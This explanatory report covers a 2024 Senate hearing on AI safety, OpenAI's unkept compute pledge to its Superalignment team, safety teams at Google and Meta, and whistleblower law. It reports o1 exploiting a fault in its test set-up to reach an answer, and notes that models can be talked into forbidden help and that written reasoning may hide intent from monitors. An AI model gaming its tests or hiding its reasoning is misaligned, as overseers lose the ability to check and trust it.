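OpenAI worded its promise in two ways. At the top of the announcement, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same share "over the next four years" for work on controlling superintelligence. There it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

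"Secured to date" limits the promise to the computing power that OpenAI had or had arranged to get by July 2023. The announcement gave no figure for the total, but the New Yorker later estimated that 20% of it might be worth more than a billion dollars.

The schedule is much harder to pin down. A source told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20%, and listed several possible readings. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports them as percentages. They are easier to compare with an invented number of chips. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips by July 2023, the readings would work out like this:

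- 20% each year for four years: the team has the use of 200 chips throughout.
- 5% a year for four years: the team has 50 chips throughout, a quarter as much.
- 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth: the team has 10 or 20 chips until July 2026, then between 140 and 170 for the last year.

The team lasted about ten months. Under the most delayed schedule, OpenAI could have given the team 10 chips out of 1,000 and then dissolved it without missing a target.

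Because the starting amount is fixed, the promised compute also becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grows. If OpenAI later had 5,000 chips, 200 would be only 4% of the total, and 50 would be 1%. The most quoted figure about the broken promise comes from four people who worked on or closely with the team. They told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker that the team had received between one and two per cent of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these passages in *OpenAI #16* (2026) and concludes that OpenAI "massively" broke its promise. But one or two per cent of everything OpenAI had is not directly comparable with 20% of what it had secured by July 2023.

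Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, and they all said that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. OpenAI set each team's budget every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between. According to these sources, the company's leadership routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

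The refusals are stronger evidence than the low percentages, because a team of about 25 people might have struggled to use a fifth of OpenAI's chips. But this team kept asking for more, and Kahn's source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. The team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one.

The sources were anonymous, and some of the New Yorker's may be the same people as Kahn's, so the two investigations may have relied on fewer than ten people in total. The New Yorker also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, it undermines the most generous interpretation, that OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later.

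OpenAI disputes that it reserved its better hardware for work that made money. In the summer of 2024, it told senators that it had always intended the 20% of compute for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was still keeping the commitment. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because it mentions many teams. However, it promised the compute for controlling *superintelligence*, and described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and prevent misuse. If OpenAI counts those efforts towards the 20%, it is not keeping its original promise.

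The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI may not have broken the promise on the narrowest reading. But the company used the pledge to show how seriously it took the problem and to recruit researchers. Leike told the New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". People who joined or stayed because of it could reasonably expect more than a small budget and repeated refusals.

### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's answer

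Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024, the week of the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI then told the remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research.

Leike explained himself in posts on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. At the hearing, Blumenthal read another passage, in which Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities until they reached a breaking point. Leike thought OpenAI should spend much more effort preparing for its next generation of models, and listed security, monitoring and effects on society among the subjects it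 had neglected.

Blumenthal asked the witnesses whether they agreed with Leike. Saunders, who had worked under Leike for much of his time at OpenAI, said Leike was describing a company that was not ready for models with catastrophic risks. He said one unsolved problem was that people could talk any existing AI system into helping with things its developer had forbidden. Mitchell, who had never worked at OpenAI, also agreed, based on her experience elsewhere in the industry.

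Saunders testified that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed". That fairly describes Leike's case, since he said much the same at the time and five of Kahn's sources supported his account. It is less certain that it describes Sutskever's. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Kahn's sources said that after Altman came back, Sutskever never returned to work or helped direct the team. Most of them thought the shortage then got worse, because only Sutskever had enough influence to get the team computing power. One disagreed and said the problem had existed from the start.

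More safety researchers left over the summer. Fortune (2024) named eight in an August article, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman. The list doesn't show why each person left. Rival companies were competing for people with these skills, and Leike went to one of them, Anthropic.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post. They thanked him and agreed that the company had to keep "elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They promised rigorous testing, "world-class security" and a tight feedback loop. Kahn says their approach puts much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

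A reasonable argument for this approach is that researchers can learn things from an existing model that they can't learn by thinking about an imaginary one. But it is a weak reason for closing the Superalignment team, which planned to experiment on existing models. The team differed from OpenAI's other safety staff mainly in what it was trying to learn from those experiments, and it needed compute to run them. The reply also left unclear whether the team had received its 20%.

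### What o1 could do

OpenAI released an early version of o1 five days before the hearing, and Saunders used it to show how fast AI was improving. As a teenager he had trained for years for an international computer science competition. He told the senators that the new system "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal", and that it had done better than he had.

OpenAI's results were more mixed. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a version of o1 that the company trained further in programming and entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model had the same ten hours as the human contestants to solve six problems, and could submit up to 50 attempts at each. It scored 213 points, better than about half of the contestants. It narrowly missed a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*.

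The model won gold in a different experiment, in which OpenAI allowed it 10,000 attempts at each problem, 200 times the limit for human contestants. It scored 362.14, which was above the gold threshold. The result shows that the model could produce gold-standard answers, but not that it could reliably pick them out from thousands of worse ones, which programmers also need to do.

Saunders therefore overstated the model's achievement and left out a condition that OpenAI had published, but he was right that the model was a big improvement. In simulated contests from the programming site Codeforces, with only ten attempts at each problem, OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors and o1 did better than 89%. The version with extra training reached 93%, and the early version available to the public reached 62%.

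His claim soon became true anyway. At the 2025 olympiad, an OpenAI system reached a gold-medal score with the same time limit and 50 attempts as the human contestants. Only five of the 330 people did better. OpenAI had not trained a model specifically for the event.

Saunders was more careful about biological weapons. He called o1 the first system to "show steps towards" that risk, and what he said about its help to experts closely follows OpenAI's findings in the o1 system card, the safety report released with the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* reports that OpenAI graded the risk medium and said non-experts could not use the model to create a biological threat. Saunders mentioned experts but not the grade or OpenAI's conclusion about non-experts.

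The blog post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024) questions that conclusion. It notes that OpenAI had graded GPT-4o low and that o1 was significantly more useful to trained experts than a Google search. It argues that the o1 result does not show whether the model could also help a novice. Saunders's use of "first" is accurate if he meant the first OpenAI model with this grade, but it would be harder to defend as a claim about every developer, because companies did not all run the same tests.

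He left out the finding in the system card that was most relevant to his old team's work. In a cybersecurity exercise, the model found a fault in the test set-up and used it to get the answer without solving the puzzle as intended. OpenAI called this harmless and said its testing systems had remained secure. It also said the behaviour showed key elements of "power seeking", which in AI research means acquiring access or resources because they help with whatever goal a system has.

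OpenAI argued that o1 could make AI *easier* to control. The model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the company thought staff might be able to monitor this reasoning for signs of manipulation. It also found the model much harder to talk into misbehaving. On a set of difficult harmful requests, GPT-4o answered safely 71% of the time and an early version of o1 93% of the time. This was real progress on the problem Saunders had described to Blumenthal, but the model still failed on about one in fifteen of these requests.

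### The witnesses disagree about AGI

Saunders used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He wrote that a company could plausibly build such a system "in as little as three years", although significant gaps remained.

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders replied that he had put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, and that many people at OpenAI talked about similar things. He thought it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years. The 10% was his estimate of the chance that such a system would exist, not that it would cause a catastrophe. He gave it to explain why he had left OpenAI, which he thought was not taking the possibility seriously enough.

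Toner said many people inside the top companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and some believed it could be one to three years away. She did not endorse either estimate and said she did not know how long there was to prepare. Blumenthal had mentioned only the shorter estimate in his opening remarks, calling one to three years "the latest prediction". Toner stressed how seriously insiders took the goal. She said the public tended to treat AGI as science fiction or marketing, but people who were spending billions of dollars on it believed it could be extraordinarily disruptive and might even lead to human extinction.

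Mitchell rejected the question, saying that after years of work on evaluating AI, she did not know what it would mean for a system to have human-level intelligence. A system can do well on many tasks that people do, but she thought it was a mistake to group those tasks together and call the result human. She thought the pursuit of AGI might be "inherently problematic" if developers did not specify which tasks they wanted a system to perform. She preferred models built for particular tasks because developers could test them more rigorously and keep them within the areas where they are useful.

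Harris told Blumenthal that the answer might not matter much. He was a sociologist by training and worked on bias, election deepfakes and harm to children. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had invited him to conferences full of researchers trying to prevent AI from wiping out humanity. Harris had found it hard to decide whether they were right, but he and the researchers wanted almost the same policies, including licensing, liability, registration and ways to show where content came from.

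Blumenthal agreed with him, and the argument is a good one for Congress, because legislators could justify most of those rules by pointing to harms that already existed. But the date matters a great deal for a developer's own preparations. Saunders doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time. Its new security measures took years to introduce, which might be fast enough if dangerous models were ten years away but much too slow if they were two.

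### The forecasts after two years

Saunders's three-year estimate runs until September 2027 if he was counting from the hearing, or until early 2027 if he made it when he resigned. By early December 2026, no AI system had clearly met OpenAI's definition of AGI. It is hard to say how close AI systems are, partly because, as Mitchell said, people disagree about what would count.

His other forecast was about danger, and a later risk rating from OpenAI offers a way to judge it. In August 2026 the company said that Astra, a model not yet released, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the highest grade in its Preparedness Framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying this showed that new models could be expected to "do quite unprecedented things in the real world". OpenAI said Astra had not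 been involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

If a critical grade counts as "catastrophically dangerous", an outcome to which Saunders gave at least a 10% chance happened within two years. The grade describes what a model could do, not how anyone has used it, and one outcome can't show whether 10% was the right estimate. Even so, his warning looks much less far-fetched than it may have seemed in 2024. OpenAI could assign the grade without deciding whether Astra was as intelligent as a person because it tested for a specific ability, which is close to what Mitchell had recommended.

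OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing development at that level. It paused some of its training for two weeks, its first pause over safety, and as of 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned training runs of one kind. It also introduced stricter isolation for its tests and more monitoring of models during training. If an automated monitor raises an alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they must stop the run. OpenAI said the new measures would increase the computing power needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. In 2024 Saunders had said that the company was reluctant to let security slow its researchers down, but by 2026 it was accepting delays and a considerable increase in computing for the sake of safety.

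But it did so late. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack had underlined "the urgency to bring safety and security up to model capabilities", which amounts to an admission that safety and security had fallen behind. Until then, OpenAI had closely monitored only its highest-risk work. The new monitoring relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, as OpenAI had proposed when it released o1. Forlini notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is trying to do. Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning. The Superalignment team had set out to work on the same problem in 2023, with a deadline of July 2027.

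## Why did former Google and Meta staff say safety teams had little power?

Mitchell and Harris, who had worked on AI ethics and election safety at Google and Meta, told the senators that ordinary promotion rules can keep safety staff away from important decisions even when no executive opposes them. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, lost an argument with executives over computing power.

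### How promotion rules weaken a safety team

Blumenthal asked whether companies reward employees for safety or for racing to market. Harris recalled that early in his time at Facebook, he told a friend of a friend that he had joined the civic integrity team. The person replied that the work sounded interesting, but that on teams like that "you can never show impact". Harris had also heard of managers asking people to show that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies, and he did not see how anyone could.

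Mitchell told Blumenthal that people who work to prevent harmful launches rise more slowly than their peers and are less likely to become leaders who can change how a company works, because "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". An engineer can cite a product and its number of users in a performance review, but nobody can prove that a launch a colleague prevented would have caused harm. More of the decisions are therefore left to people promoted for launching products. Earlier in the hearing, Mitchell had said that companies like having responsible AI teams "so that they can tell senators that they have them", but that those teams are usually "left out of the room" for critical decisions about the technology.

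Neither witness gave promotion figures. Harris's main example was one remark by an acquaintance, though both witnesses said they had heard similar things across the industry. The companies have the personnel records that could settle the question.

The argument also fits some kinds of safety work better than others. A team handling common abuses can count what it removes. In a 2021 statement printed in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*, Facebook said it had taken down tens of thousands of pages, groups and accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory. An employee could put that number in a performance review. It is much harder to show the value of preventing a rare disaster, or of advising against a product before anyone has built it. Mitchell's work at Google was mostly of this second kind.

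### The bear, and the audience that TikTok took

Harris said that people in at least two of the biggest tech companies tell a story in which the companies are running from a bear, which stands for senators and other regulators. The bear eventually catches the slowest company and eats it. Hendrix's transcript gives the moral as "just don't be the second slowest", which must be a slip or a transcription error, since the bear eats only the slowest. Harris explained that as long as a company can point to another that is doing worse on trust and safety (the work of keeping abuse and fraud off a platform), it thinks it is spending enough.

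Blumenthal concluded that all the tech companies follow this strategy, which was more than Harris had said. Fear of being last could instead give every company a reason to improve, but only while it is unclear who will be last. Harris cited reports that Elon Musk had let go 81% of Twitter's staff after buying it, which left the other platforms with a rival they could easily beat.

Harris's second example was from Facebook. According to *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), the company set out in 2018 to make time on its platforms "time well spent", with fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok took the audience for viral videos, and Facebook and Instagram ended up promoting reels, a very similar product, to win it back. Harris concluded that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one fills the gap.

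The example is weaker than it sounds because Harris gave no figures to show that the change at Facebook helped TikTok, which might have won that audience anyway. People also disagree about whether the change made Facebook safer. Facebook said in its 2021 statement that conversations between family and friends are better for people's well-being, but it was responding to a claim that the new ranking had amplified polarizing and hateful content.

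### When competition defeats restraint

A New York Times article that Harris attached to his testimony gives a better example. Google had built technology similar to ChatGPT but held it back. Within nine days of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, its top lawyer, had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discussed product safety, to go along with it. In his slides, he proposed a "green lane" for faster approvals and asked what else Google could do to speed them up.

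Jen Gennai, Google's director of responsible innovation, attended the meeting. She remembered Walker asking for people's concerns and adding, "Let's get in line." She also remembered a cloud executive insisting that his standards were as high as ever and that everything would go through a review. The executives compromised by limiting the release and calling the chatbot an experiment.

A Google spokeswoman told the Times that the council had no power to decide how the company would release its products. By her account, Walker did not need the council's permission, but this also supports Mitchell's complaint, because the council could advise against a launch but not prevent one. The day after the September 2024 hearing, Walker (2024), in *Written Testimony of Kent Walker*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Google's business "relies on earning the trust of our users".

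The Times article contains some evidence for Walker's point, which is a serious objection to Harris's argument. When Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, researchers found that it had made a mistake about a telescope. The company's shares fell almost 8%, reducing its value by more than $100 billion. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for writing scientific articles, three days after its release. Facebook made a similar argument in 2021, when it said that hateful content is bad for advertisers and therefore for business.

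Reputation seems to influence companies most when a failure is quick, public and easy to trace to one of them. Even then, it may not make a company more cautious. Two months after its mistake about the telescope, Google merged its two AI laboratories to develop a stronger model.

Customers can also demand safety. Toner told the senators that, according to recent surveys, people are less likely to use a product if its description mentions AI, so companies could earn more by making AI trustworthy. This argument works when mistakes harm the buyer, as an unreliable diagnostic tool would harm a hospital, but it fails when the product harms someone else, as when a teenager uses an app to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. Toner gave credit card fraud as an example of how law can change this, saying that banks invented better ways to prevent it when new rules made them pay for it.

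Harris's rule therefore holds mainly where caution immediately loses a company users or sales, rivals do not take the same precautions, and the harm falls on people who are not its customers. Much of the work of election and child safety teams meets these conditions.

### What happened to Harris's two teams at Meta

Harris testified that the two teams he had worked on, civic integrity and responsible AI, no longer existed. That was true, but Meta had moved many of their members to other teams.

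Facebook broke up Civic Integrity, its team for elections and politically fragile countries, in early December 2020. The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*, based on internal memos, reports that roughly 300 people were to join a larger organization, Central Integrity. Vice describes the move as part of a broader reshuffle, soon after an election that executives believed had gone well. By the 2022 midterms, about 60 people at Meta worked mainly on elections, while others split their time between elections and other work, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*.

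Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The company said most members would join the generative AI group and some would go to AI infrastructure, according to The Financial Express' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). Meta wanted them closer to the development of its main products, and said it would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development". TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* reports that Meta had already laid off some of the team's members earlier that year.

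Harris did not mention a third team, Responsible Innovation, which Meta disbanded in September 2022. Its roughly two dozen engineers and ethics experts looked for possible harms in new products. Fortune (2022) reports that Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals and would reassign most of the staff, but did not guarantee everyone a job.

Moving safety staff into product teams could solve the problem Mitchell described, because the staff would be present when those teams make decisions. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*, though generally critical, accepts that this makes some sense. But the staff may then report to a manager whose promotion depends on launching the product. A separate team can object more freely but is easier to ignore. Whether Meta's change helped depends largely on who reviews these employees' work and whether they can take a concern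 to someone above the product manager, and Meta's statement covered neither. According to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025), the company reorganized its AI teams again in May 2025 to release products faster, which makes it even harder to tell what became of the safety work.

### Did trust and safety teams shrink?

Harris also said that trust and safety teams across the industry had "shrunk dramatically" in two years. Blumenthal asked whether this was true of every company, and Harris referred him to *Big Tech Backslide*, a report he had filed with his testimony. The report, by the advocacy group Free Press (2023), found that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had removed 17 policies against hate and disinformation. These are social media platforms, so the report is only indirect evidence about teams that test AI models.

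Free Press's findings are also better evidence about policies than about team size. When Free Press presented them to a Canadian parliamentary committee, it said the three companies had laid off nearly 40,000 employees, according to openparliament.ca. That figure covers all kinds of staff, as does the 81% that Harris gave for Twitter. *Social media giants criticized for weakening safety measures ahead of 2024 elections*, from Digital Watch, attributes more than 20,000 of the layoffs to Meta, including content moderators and a team building a fact-checking tool. It attributes about 12,600 to Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, where the effect on moderation was unclear. The companies cut some safety jobs, but these figures do not show how many.

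Meta still had a very large moderation workforce. In answers to senators after a January 2024 hearing, Meta (2024) said it employed "tens of thousands of human reviewers", whose duties included checking Facebook and Instagram accounts. The day after Harris testified, Meta described its election work to the Intelligence Committee, including links to official voting information. Harris could still be right, because the teams he worked on helped decide what the company's rules and products should be, and a company can lose much of that expertise while keeping the reviewers who apply the rules to posts and accounts.

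PolitiFact's findings only partly support the word "backslide". Most of the platforms' policies on election misinformation had not changed since the 2022 midterms, but enforcement was inconsistent and layoffs had made fact-checking harder. Competition was not the only cause of the retreat, which an AFP report in The Jakarta Post (2023) links to cost-cutting and to pressure from right-wing groups that accused Meta and Google of suppressing free speech.

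Harris volunteered one exception that he said Blumenthal would not like. He said TikTok had improved and had hired many of the people other companies let go. Digital Watch also describes TikTok as the only major platform without significant rollbacks of its election policies. But according to Free Press' *Democracy Deferred* (2024), of the platforms that replied to the group's questions, only TikTok did not promise to moderate VIP accounts by the same standards as ordinary ones.

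Harris therefore described TikTok both as the less responsible rival that took Facebook's audience and as the company that was investing in safety. Fear of regulation might explain the change, since Congress had passed a law in April 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it.

### What Mitchell wanted companies to study and write down

In *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee*, Mitchell (2024) mainly criticizes developers for collecting enormous amounts of data without studying what is in it. She introduces this criticism with an incident from 2015, when she worked at Microsoft. She gave an image-describing system photographs of a huge oil storage terminal explosion that had wounded dozens of people, and the system commented on how great it was because its training data contained so many positive remarks.

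Mitchell told the senators that building a model was like baking without a recipe. A cook knows roughly what an extra egg will do to a cake, but no mature science predicts how a change in training data will change a model. Researchers could develop one by changing part of the data, retraining the model and comparing the results, starting with small models. Mitchell wanted the government to fund this research and to make companies document their data. Those records would help people check claims like Google's statement that its PaLM model could translate Bengali without having seen matching Bengali and English sentences. Mitchell doubted that claim because developers rarely know their data that well.

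She thought this approach would help with both everyday harms and threats to humanity, since a model is most likely to do something dangerous if its training data contains something similar. But she acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can develop abilities their data does not contain. Studying the data would also be less useful for behaviour a model finds by trial and error, as o1 may have done when it exploited a fault in its test.

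To help developers foresee harms, Mitchell proposed a chart for them to fill in before they build anything. It lists the people who will use a system and the people it will affect, including those the developer did not intend, and covers what happens to each group in intended and unintended situations. With a photo-editing app, an intended user might improve a holiday picture, while an unintended user might make a fake nude image of a classmate who never chose to use the app. The chart would make it harder for a company to claim that an obvious misuse was unforeseeable, but it can't guarantee that developers will think of everything. Mitchell (2023) had acknowledged this difficulty in *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell*, where she compared predicting every harm to catching fish in the sea with bare hands.

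At Google, launches earned employees credit towards promotion, so Mitchell decided to turn ethical work into something they could launch. She and her colleagues invented the model card, a short document, published with a model, that describes the model's intended uses, its limitations and how well it works for different groups of people.

Suppose a developer tests a face-recognition system on 900 men and 100 women, and it correctly identifies 99% of the men but only 70% of the women. Its overall score is 96%, which looks excellent. A model card with results by sex would show the gap, and a developer who knows the card must include those results has a reason to fix the gap before launch.

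Model cards became common, but their quality varies by company. In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the companies that had signed the White House commitments what they had done. Most offered some form of model card to show they had met their promise of public reporting. In the resulting article, which Harris also filed, the magazine concluded that more work was needed because companies could meet the promise with very different amounts of detail.

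Mitchell therefore wanted Congress to require documentation at every stage, from preparing the data to releasing the product. Companies could show confidential parts to approved auditors. She preferred laws that specify what a company must demonstrate, such as fair results for different groups, rather than how it builds a model. A rule that bars a system from inferring people's gender, for example, might prevent a developer from checking whether the system discriminates against women.

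### The argument over Hugging Face

Late in the hearing, Harris criticized Mitchell's employer. Blumenthal had brought up a study of a public dataset that developers used to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the dataset contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) reports more than 1,000 verified instances. Both Blumenthal and Harris said "thousands".

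When the study came out in December 2023, one of its researchers said that legitimate platforms could stop offering the old model for download. Hugging Face replied that it regularly worked with regulators and child safety groups to identify and remove abusive material, according to Fortune (2023). Eight months later the model was still there. Harris contacted the companies involved just before publishing IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway, which had created the model, then removed its copy from Hugging Face. Harris told the senators that he might or might not have prompted the removal. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

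Harris said Hugging Face and another site, Civitai, had chosen not to take down other versions, and that users had since uploaded dozens more. He asked why a company would let anyone upload a file under the name of a model known to have this problem. He added he respected Mitchell's research and did not expect her to answer for Hugging Face.

Mitchell answered, "I wasn't aware of that." She called it very important information and offered to follow up. She said that searching a dataset for illegal images can itself break the law, so researchers have to determine whether the material is there without looking at it, and they risk removing harmless content by mistake. She asked for the government's help.

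That is an obstacle to cleaning up a dataset, but it does not explain why Hugging Face kept copies of a model that Stanford had already identified by name. Deleting them would not have required anyone to look at an illegal image. Finding every model derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have been harder, since some have other names and lawful uses. Mitchell's answer also fits her own account of safety staff, since she is Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist and apparently did not know about a decision that raised an obvious ethical question.

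The problem continued after the hearing. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) in November, the child safety group Thorn said that people were still using the model to generate abuse material and that companies could still prevent more of it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later found models on the site designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which violated the site's policies. Hugging Face removed some but not all of them after Transformer sent it the links.

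Blumenthal then asked about open-source AI more generally. Harris preferred the term "open weights" for models whose weights anyone can download. He warned that a company can never recall such a model, and said Congress should not exempt these models from any AI law. He said companies had pushed hard for an exemption in the European Union, and he expected them to try again in Washington.

Mitchell said openness was a matter of degree. At Hugging Face she had worked on "gating", which requires people to give personal information or complete a training course before they can download a model or dataset. A host can set stricter conditions for riskier models without closing off every model. This would preserve much of the value of open models, which outside researchers can examine without relying on the developer's account.

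Gating may discourage casual misuse, but it protects a model only until one approved user shares a copy. Meta's LLaMA model leaked despite gating. Meta's legal and policy teams had objected to making it openly available, according to the Times article that Harris filed, but Mark Zuckerberg wanted to release something quickly. In early 2023 Meta gave the model to 4,000 outside researchers, and within days someone had posted it on the message board 4chan, where people could download it without Meta's approval.

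## What were former employees free to say, and did Congress protect them?

When Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, he found that the company gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He told Blumenthal that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and that those who signed could not tell anyone they had signed. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said this had made him aware of the legal position of employees who want to talk about problems.

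### OpenAI's exit contract

The news site Vox made the contract public on 17 May 2024, the week that Leike and Sutskever resigned. The Vox passage quoted in Willison (2024) matches Saunders's account and adds that the ban on criticism lasted for life. The equity at stake was vested, meaning employees had already earned it. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) notes secrecy agreements are common in the technology industry, but this threat was unusual even there. According to the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had used such agreements since at least 2017, and signers had unlimited liability for any later harm they did to its finances or reputation.

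Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who later spoke about Microsoft's test in India, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. His refusal put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed. The scarcity of public criticism from former staff before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

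Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision. A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, particularly when they can't ask former colleagues what happened in their cases.

OpenAI changed its position within a week of the Vox report. On 23 May it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (Bloomberg News, 2024) reports that the company also removed non-disparagement clauses from its exit papers and released former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Jason Kwon, the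 chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

This was a substantial concession, and Saunders did not mention it when he described the contract to Blumenthal four months later. His account of what he had found in February was accurate, but by September OpenAI had dropped the terms for most people. OpenAI described the change inconsistently, however. In August a spokesperson said the company had voided the provisions for "all current and former employees", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). That same week, OpenAI kept some exceptions in a letter to five senators, NDTV reported.

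The change also left employees' duty of confidentiality in place. A former employee could now say that OpenAI was careless, but might still break a contract by revealing an internal document that proved it. The same duty had limited what Toner could tell the senators.

One or more anonymous whistleblowers had meanwhile complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Their lawyer, Kohn (2024), said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that OpenAI's secrecy agreements clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, and might also obstruct justice. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

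Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, took up the complaint. He asked Altman for the revised agreements and for records of every request employees had made since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had approved each one (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. Other members of Congress wrote that August to ask about the company's "Integrity Line", a telephone line for employees' concerns, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

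### Why a skipped safety test might not count

Toner, Saunders and Mitchell asked Congress for stronger whistleblower protections, which forbid employers to punish workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Toner said existing laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the industry's worrying practices were legal. An employee would have to guess whether a concern was "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC to protect them. Blumenthal agreed that failing to develop safety features might be unethical and harmful without being illegal.

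Mitchell said she had to work out by herself when an employee may report a danger and when doing so breaks a confidentiality agreement. She said an employee who gets it wrong could lose their job and then be unable to pay a lawyer. She wanted an agency that people could call with a hypothetical question. Saunders also asked for a contact point in government, staffed by people who understood the subject and could act on what they heard.

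Suppose an engineer works in California for a privately owned AI developer. In July 2024, she learns that the company released a model without running the biological risk test promised in its published policy. Because of that, she doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. She wants to report this to the government without losing her job.

She could go to the SEC, since federal law protects people who report possible securities violations to it. But she would have to present the safety problem as a financial one, perhaps by showing that the company had raised money by telling investors it ran every test. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires a financial complaint. It protects employees of publicly traded companies, and of those companies' contractors, who report shareholder fraud (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). An engineer at Google or Meta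 could try to use it, but our engineer probably could not, because her company's shares are not publicly traded.

Contract law might help her keep her equity if she left. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board severely restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, although its decision did not apply to supervisors, as IT Brew notes. If the company asked her to sign such a clause, she could challenge it. The challenge would not stop the company from dismissing her or release her from confidentiality. She also couldn't sue the company for breaking its promise to run the test, because it had made that promise to the public, not to her.

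California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a government agency or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation. No law required the test in 2024, so her best argument would be that the company broke laws against deceptive business practices by advertising a test it did not run. That might work if the company had named the test and said it would always run it. The argument would be much harder to make about an assurance like the one Altman gave the Senate, in which he mentioned testing but not how much.

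The gap in protection was therefore narrower than it sounded at the hearing, because a good lawyer could find some argument that the law covered the engineer. But the engineer would not know whether she was protected until she had risked her job and a court had ruled.

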